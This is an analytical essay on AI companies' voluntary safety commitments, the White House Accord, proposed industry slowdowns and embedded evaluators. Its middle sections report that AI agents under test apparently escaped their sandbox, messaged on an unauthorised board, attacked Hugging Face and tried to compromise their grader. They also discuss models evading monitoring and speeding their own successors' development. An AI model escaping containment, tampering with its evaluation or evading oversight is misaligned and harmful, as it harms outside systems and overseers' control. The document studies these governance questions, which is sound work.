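OpenAI's August pause is the one most clearly connected to an earlier promise. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, so evidence that Astra might be at that level gave OpenAI a reason to slow down. But the framework had not made OpenAI monitor the model that escaped in July. Fortune (2026) reports that in February, safety experts had accused the company of skipping safeguards that the framework required for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The agents in the July attack reportedly ran by themselves for days, which seems to meet even that narrower test.

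No rival's conduct triggered these stops. OpenAI did not stop in order to assist a competitor, the case its Charter envisages, and Anthropic did not say that its rivals had become careful enough for its own clause to apply. Amodei's November delay best fits Anthropic's statement that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Security needs explain the August and September pauses better. A company whose agents can leave a test environment can't be sure what they will do next, to outsiders or to its own systems, so stopping to repair the environment is in its interest even if competitors carry on. Chemical makers similarly reduced accidents that wrecked their own plants but neglected emissions that mostly harmed other people. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents also came close together, so each lost less ground to the other than if it had stopped alone.

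Liability probably mattered too, though a company has little reason to say so in public. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. A second attack after a known failure would have been much harder to defend in court. Public pressure is even harder to separate from the other motives, because the incidents that exposed the security problems also drew closer scrutiny to the companies, as Axios notes.

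No single incident forced Anthropic's November pause, so it needs another explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary steps as a way to show that it believes in the laws he wants. He rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. He also argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice.

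If he is right, stopping first may pay. Suppose that both firms in the repeated game have dropped review and earn 7 each. A restores it alone for one period and earns 4. After that, either B joins for good and each earns 10, or A gives up and both return to 7. If p is the chance that B joins, A gains by trying when

4 + d(10p + 7(1 − p))/(1 − d) > 7/(1 − d),

which simplifies to p > 1/d − 1. At a discount rate of 10% a year, d is 0.91, and A should try if it sees more than about a 10% chance that B will follow. With the additional one-in-four yearly risk of collapse, d is 0.68 and the chance must exceed about 47%. A pause with a fixed end resembles this trial, because the firm can limit its loss in advance. The calculation fails if falling behind for one period means falling behind permanently.

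thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed by the strategy. The blogger objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI in order to lead on safety, which encourages others to race as well, and considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. On this account Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and at other times has its hand forced in ways that are not obvious.

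The costs are real, though nobody outside the companies can check their size. Amodei called Anthropic's delays "costly", and the company accepted them less than two weeks after listing its shares. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and had fallen to around $1.3 trillion when Scripps News reported the pause. Most of that fall must have come before investors could react to the news, so it doesn't show what they thought of the decision.

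On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published one by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). They also said that OpenAI would not build superintelligence if doing so meant that people lost control of the future, and asked every frontier laboratory to be willing to make the same commitment. Unlike the Charter's promise, this one does not depend on a rival's progress, but it lets OpenAI decide when control is at risk.

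## Voluntary commitments to governments, from 2023 to the White House Accord

AI companies have made several joint safety promises to governments, including one at the White House in 2023, one at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and another at the White House in September 2026. Unlike the promises OpenAI and Anthropic each made alone, these are pacts, because each company could expect its rivals to accept the same burden. None of the three set a penalty for breaking it.

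### What companies promised in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangers, with the help of outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
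- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can do and how safe they are
- do research on risks to society
- use AI to address major social problems

The July wording covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then available, so a company could release a weaker model without testing it. When the second group signed, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

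Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had done what they promised. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the text, such as "insider threat detection program". A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

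| Company | Indicators met | Member of the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | No |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | No |
| Cohere | 43% | No |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |

The average is 53%. (The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but its averages only work out if Adobe scored 50%.)

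A company could have scored badly without breaking its promises, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required it to publish anything. The study therefore measures how much of the pact an outsider could check, which averaged about half, 15 months or more after most of the companies had signed. In the repeated game between two firms, neither knows when to retaliate if it can't tell whether the other broke the agreement or kept it without saying so.

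Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. The average is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, but the company scores that the paper describes fit the lower figure. It is sensible for companies to withhold some of this information, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. That reason applies less to rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, which are useless if outsiders don't know about them. The average score for disclosing these rewards was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.

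Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. But all 16 had reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since describing what a model can do also advertises it. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but it is inflated because the eight companies that made no models of that kind got the points anyway. The other eight averaged 83.9%.

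The researchers also scored generously. Meta received its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers came to doubt whether commitments as vague as "protecting children" mean much.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help members keep voluntary commitments, so membership may have raised their scores. But these companies are also among the richest in AI, with the most staff to write safety documents. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the September group, at 69% against 45%, but they were the same six companies plus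 Inflection, which scored 37%. The groups overlap too much for the scores to separate the effects of joining the forum, signing early and being large.

They also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies do. A company may already have been testing its models, and nobody recorded what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on the steps they took to meet each commitment. They also want commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

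### The Seoul promise not to release a dangerous model

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 came closer to that standard. Sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit and four joined later. The signatories included developers from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards. If safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

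Having a deadline seems to have helped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. METR, which later helped examine OpenAI's internal systems, listed twelve companies with published frameworks that year, but eight of the twenty signatories were not on the list.

The document xAI published was a draft. The company said it would revise the draft within three months, but it missed that deadline and published the final version in August 2025. In July it had released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report, and it published the report about six weeks later.

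Google was also late with a report. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its safety work. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and it had labelled the March release experimental. The Seoul text required public transparency but did not say whether a report had to appear before a release or how soon after, so it did not clearly settle the dispute, and nobody was responsible for ruling on it.

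Companies have since loosened the harder part of the promise without formally leaving the pact. The Seoul text made no exception for a company whose rivals were careless, but OpenAI and Anthropic now make some of their promises depend on what rivals do. Either company could defend this by pointing out that the Seoul text let each signatory set and revise its own thresholds, but that freedom also meant the other signatories could rely little on the promise.

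### The Accord's four layers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The summer's break-ins by AI agents had alarmed the public, and some of the companies' leaders had called for slower development. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four "layers of controls and audits":

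1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
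3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Five chief executives signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had all made similar promises in the 2023 commitments, so their absence leaves a large gap in the new pact.

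The wording is also softer than "accord" suggests. Blaze Media's *It’s a big deal that the landmark new AI agreement is shockingly* points out that the companies wrote that they "should implement" the four layers. A later sentence more firmly commits each company to the controls and audits, whether or not anyone requires them.

The September text gave no date for any of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could hire different auditors to examine different things. Trump called the text "morally binding", but it names nobody to enforce it and specifies no penalties.

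The lack of a common test matters most for the third layer. An auditor who asks whether controls are "operating as intended" compares them with the company's own intentions. A developer that meant to monitor 1% of its agents' actions and did so would pass, while one that meant to monitor all of them and managed 95% would fail. The chemical industry's auditors had the same problem when they certified management practices without measuring emissions.

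### Deadlines for December and January

The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to some dates. CNA quotes the White House statement on most of these dates, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* gives more details.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
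| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

This improves on the September text, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. The Seoul deadline also suggests that large developers will usually produce a document by an agreed date, if only just. But the steps are in an awkward order. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and the board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due. The published milestones include no promise to publish audit results and no date for a first audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having examined a model.

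The signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed that auditing internal controls requires standards. This gives the forum a larger role than it had in 2023 and 2024, when it mainly wrote guidance. A common audit standard from the forum could make the companies' results comparable, which the Accord alone doesn't do. But like the chemical makers' association, the forum belongs to the companies that would be audited under its standard. The nuclear operators' institute also belonged to its industry, but it had inspectors, ratings and a regulator's backing, and nothing published about the December meeting indicates that the forum will have any of these.

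The forum's membership at the end of 2024 doesn't match the Accord's signatories either. Amazon and Microsoft were members but haven't signed the Accord, while Nvidia and xAI signed it but weren't members.

### Whether anyone could stop a release

Most of the promises in these three pacts concern monitoring models, rather than limiting what they may do or deciding whether to release them.

| Term | What it gives people | Can they stop a release? |
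|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers (2023) | Knowledge of a model's dangers | The term gives no such power |
| Empowered safety teams (2023) | Staff with some authority over risks | Only if their company lets them |
| Risk thresholds (Seoul) | A promise not to develop or deploy | Yes, but the company sets the threshold and judges the risk |
| Internal controls (Accord) | Monitoring, and limits on access to other systems | The term gives no such power |
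| Internal team (Accord) | Power to get faults fixed | Possibly |
| External auditor (Accord) | An outside assessment | No |
| Board committee (Accord) | Reports, and a duty to see faults fixed | Possibly |

Only the Seoul commitments contain a promise not to release a model. The 2023 promise to empower safety teams could have led to something similar, but Wang and colleagues found evidence that it was kept at only two companies, Google and Inflection. Google, for instance, had built safety assessments into its launch process. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not receive the point for this promise.

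Under the Accord, the board committee is the body most likely to stop a release. Its directors must ensure that the company fixes a problem, and they could reasonably tell it to hold the product back in the meantime. But the Accord doesn't require the fix to come before the release. If an auditor reported in March that a model sometimes evades its monitoring, the company could release the model in April, repair the monitoring in June and claim to have kept every promise. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra went further than the Accord requires.

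One clause does limit what the AI itself may do, by barring models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. It responds directly to the summer's incidents. A company could comply by blocking a model's internet access, by making the model ask before it acts, or by using a second AI system to stop dangerous actions, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. The clause protects other people's computers but lets the company decide whether a person remains in charge of the agent.

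None of the four layers reserves a decision for a person, either. A developer could let its models choose most of its research projects, write the code, run the safety tests and draft the report for the board, and it would still comply if the directors received the report and asked for repairs. Their oversight would be nominal if they lacked the time or knowledge to question the report. Other voluntary codes at least mention human oversight; Canada's code for generative AI, for example, lists it among its commitments.

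The Accord also does not specify how much access an auditor must have. A yearly visit would satisfy it, but an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access, would be better able to notice if nobody was reading the reports.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire force

A company that breaks a public promise can face legal trouble, even if the promise was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It has to show that the company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that the claim mattered to their decisions. The case would be fairly simple if a developer told customers that an independent auditor checks its controls when no auditor exists.

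The Accord may help the FTC here. It states that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so a company could hardly argue that it was speaking only to the president. The December milestones also help, because a statement has to be definite, such as "We have hired an auditor," before anyone can prove it false. "Our controls are robust" is an opinion, and a company can keep a promise to "aim" for a board meeting just by trying to hold one.

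FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters the day after the Accord was signed, and Axios reported that it had been going on for weeks, so it can't have begun as a response to a breach. It could still produce the evidence that the Accord's other members lack, because the FTC, unlike a rival company, can demand internal records.

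This deterrent has weaknesses. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. An order to stop misleading people may cost a company much less than it gains by cutting oversight. The law on deception also applies only to companies that make claims. Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign the Accord, so they can't be punished for breaking it, and a cautious signatory will learn to promise less. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the new government task force working with the companies on the Accord. That could make him better informed about their promises or more reluctant to discredit one of the president's projects.

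Government buyers could do more. If an agency wrote the four layers into a contract, a company that ignored them would risk losing the contract, and one that knowingly lied about them to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how much pressure a large customer can apply, but the Pentagon applied it against a limit on AI, and no buyer has to use its power in favour of oversight.

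Shareholders can bring a similar claim to the FTC's if a listed company makes false statements that affect its share price. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Nvidia and now Anthropic are all listed. Judges tend to dismiss suits over vague optimism, so definite promises again matter most. The board committee creates another risk, because under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore warnings of serious wrongdoing. Shareholders seldom win these suits, but a director who has an auditor's critical report on file can't easily claim not to have known. This gives named people a personal reason to read the reports, which may be the Accord's most useful effect.

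Legislatures can also make voluntary commitments legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has done this in part for the safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, lists the earlier White House commitments among the existing building blocks for national rules. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal came in the same week as a draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The Accord states only that it "may make sense" to write its steps into law over time.

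Finally, a government can make a voluntary arrangement hard to refuse. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system to examine frontier models before public release. A developer that also needs federal contracts, or fears an investigation, may not feel free to decline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, reports that the administration completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Such pressure can work quickly, but if the terms are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has met them or whether officials treat every company alike.

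### A common starting point or a substitute for law

Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. In a post that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces, he welcomed that the head of "every major American lab" had committed to audits and reviews. That phrase leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, but getting Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's president to sign the same document is still an achievement, given how much else they disagree about. Huang argued on commercial grounds that safety doesn't conflict with innovation, because companies earn trust through safety.

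The best case for the Accord is that it makes later steps easier. Congress can take years to pass a law, and nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. If six companies hire auditors now, those auditors will learn which records to ask for and which tests are informative, and a later law could build on their work. The Accord may also make each company more confident that the others will accept outside checks. In the version of the game where customers leave a firm that drops review while the other keeps it, that confidence can be enough to keep both firms careful. Amodei, who wants much stricter rules, signed the Accord but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

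Critics think the pledge takes the place of binding rules. The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Basu reads this as treating the matter as finished. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in October that the White House seemed to have gone "the other direction" from its June order on examining models before release (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). A Newsweek commentary, as summarised by Newsroom America, argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Some commentators also complained that the controls are unclear and don't seem to apply to the rest of the industry.

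The history since 2023 gives the critics some support. The first commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and Congress had still passed no general law on frontier AI when the companies signed the Accord. But the promises may not have caused the delay, since Congress has also failed to legislate on many technologies whose makers had pledged nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept asking for federal rules, which would be surprising if they had signed to avoid them.

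The critics' argument applies more strongly to officials than to companies. A president who opposes regulation can point to the Accord whenever an AI system causes trouble, and its vague sentence about future laws sets no condition that would require him to change his position. The signatories could have promised, for example, to jointly support a binding law if any of them missed the January deadline or refused to show the government its audit. The Super Intelligence Force was created on 4 October, and its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about 1 February, the day after the signatories' deadline.

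## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI development together

The companies' promises to governments set no limit on how fast they may improve their models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier developers agree on such limits. He worried that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that people might lose control of the process. By the start of December, Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside evaluators access, but no companies had publicly agreed to slow down together.

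### How people could lose the direction of AI research

People at an AI company decide which problems to study, which experiments to run and which results to trust. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes how much of the rest of the work the company already leaves to its model Claude. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. In a project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, Claude agents designed every experiment. Over 800 cumulative hours, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in roughly a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

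Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a project. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

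In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, a level it calls AL4, up from under 1% in February. The company notes that its own models made the ratings. The 26% is too high if the models overrate Claude's part in the work, and the growth is exaggerated if newer models rate more generously than older ones. The figure also doesn't measure whether the supervisors understood the work or merely approved it.

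METR, the non-profit that helped examine OpenAI's internal systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. If both estimates are right, the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Researchers still directed the work and used the models mostly as assistants, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon".

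Managers who approved projects they could no longer follow would oversee them in name only. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. It also warns that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, until people lose control of the systems.

### From a conditional pause to a slower pace

In the June essay, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way it could verify. A meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

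The attack on Hugging Face made the idea more urgent. In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on their ability to exploit software flaws. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how the agents escaped their restricted environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems and also tried to compromise the program grading them.

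On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The letter did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

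On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown, both because AI was speeding up AI research and because of the Hugging Face attack. The attack did little damage, but he argued that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could do a great deal. He feared that within 6–12 months such a group might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production safeguards for the test. Both objections weaken the forecast, but the agents did leave an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep closed.

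Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can, so he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He does not want companies to stop training. They should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

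1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who have continuing, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He wrote that these steps need not come strictly in order. This changed Anthropic's position from June, when it had made a pause depend on laboratories in several countries. American companies could now start before China agreed to anything, and Anthropic promised to take the first step alone.

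### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted

All three quickly backed the proposal but promised very different amounts. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they endorsed "variations" of it.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, called embedded evaluators a "great idea", and said OpenAI would admit them too. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also welcomed federal safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He did not commit OpenAI to a particular limit on its progress.

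Musk posted "Dario is right", which supports the argument but does not commit xAI to anything. Hassabis also expressed support but does not appear to have committed Google DeepMind to any of the three steps. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few entities control oversight. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with the call to slow down.

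The first step was therefore the only part of the plan that a second company promised to copy, and it lets outsiders watch but doesn't slow anybody down. In the repeated game between two firms, better information helps a pact last, but the firms still have to agree on what they are promising.

### Five principles for legislation

At the end of November, Amodei set out what a law on frontier AI should contain. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises some of the details.

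| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require one before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and not only before release |
| Testing and auditing | Have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and let the government block release, training or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Make Anthropic's voluntary step compulsory |
| Speed limits | Prevent full recursive self-improvement, so that people stay involved in AI development |
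| Pacing | Slow the frontier enough for safety work to keep up |

The rules on internal use matter because a company can speed up its research with a model it never sells. METR traced the acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. A law that applied only at release would not have covered them.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to game them. Giving officials the power to block a training run would restrain such a company more, and it would also give people outside the companies a say in the direction of AI research.

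### What the embedded evaluators can see and publish

Amodei proposed that evaluators have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic came fairly close to this in October, when it gave six METR employees hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes four narrower projects that OpenAI announced in November.

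| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with some data off limits |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Narrow scope, and it needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own controls | Six people for four months |
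| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two defined assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish |

OpenAI's assessors can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only as each project requires. A bank supervisor who could see only the files relevant to one agreed question would probably miss a problem in another department. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations good choices but says the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the projects as part of its duties under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. OpenAI describes the projects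 as a first phase, so broader access may follow.

Publication was harder to negotiate than access. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic has since agreed that it can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may object to them publicly without revealing the redacted text. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

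METR's November report on Anthropic raised the same conflict between secrecy and safety as the embedded programme, though the study began earlier and is separate. According to Infobae, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other developers "a road map" for going faster.

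That is a serious reason, since a report meant to support a slowdown should not help rivals speed up. But a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything about its pace. Even with the redactions, METR could tell the public that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR could hardly have known this without access to the private data.

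Six evaluators may also be too few. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process. Six people could spend most of their time just reading what Anthropic's staff and models produce.

The companies choose their evaluators, which raises doubts about independence. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. In September, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators that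 have no other significant business with the companies and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. A fixed fee would meet the second condition, but an evaluator that hopes to renew such a large contract still has a reason to be lenient.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though it uses their models for free. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. These ties are a fair reason to want a second evaluator that Anthropic did not pick. Even so, METR published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic two weeks before the company listed its shares.

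### What a joint slowdown would have to specify

A pact needs a limit that the companies can measure, such as a cap on how fast a model's score grows on a capability index. METR used Anthropic's version of such an index and found growth of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a pact had capped growth at twice the earlier rate, Anthropic would have appeared to comply, but its actual growth could have been well above the cap. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress. An outsider with data only on released models would have estimated a lower figure, about 1.7.

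Computing power is easier to count, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A cap on training compute alone might therefore have done little to curb it. The cap would have more effect if AI systems ever did nearly all the research, because computing power would then be the main constraint on progress.

A waiting period would be even simpler to check. To verify Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research, for example, an embedded evaluator would only need to compare two dates. The wait gives people a fixed time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one. It would slow research by less than 14 days per model, because staff can keep working with the previous model.

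The companies would also need to agree on when the limit starts to apply and who decides that it has. Anthropic's own policy shows the difficulty. It sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its position. If each company judged itself, the pact would probably slow the most cautious one first.

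METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle apply one standard to both, but the pact would need evaluators inside every member. The reported terms give METR access and the right to publish, but no power to order a company to stop. It might also miss a training run that a company hid, though a government that can inspect data centres could look for undeclared runs.

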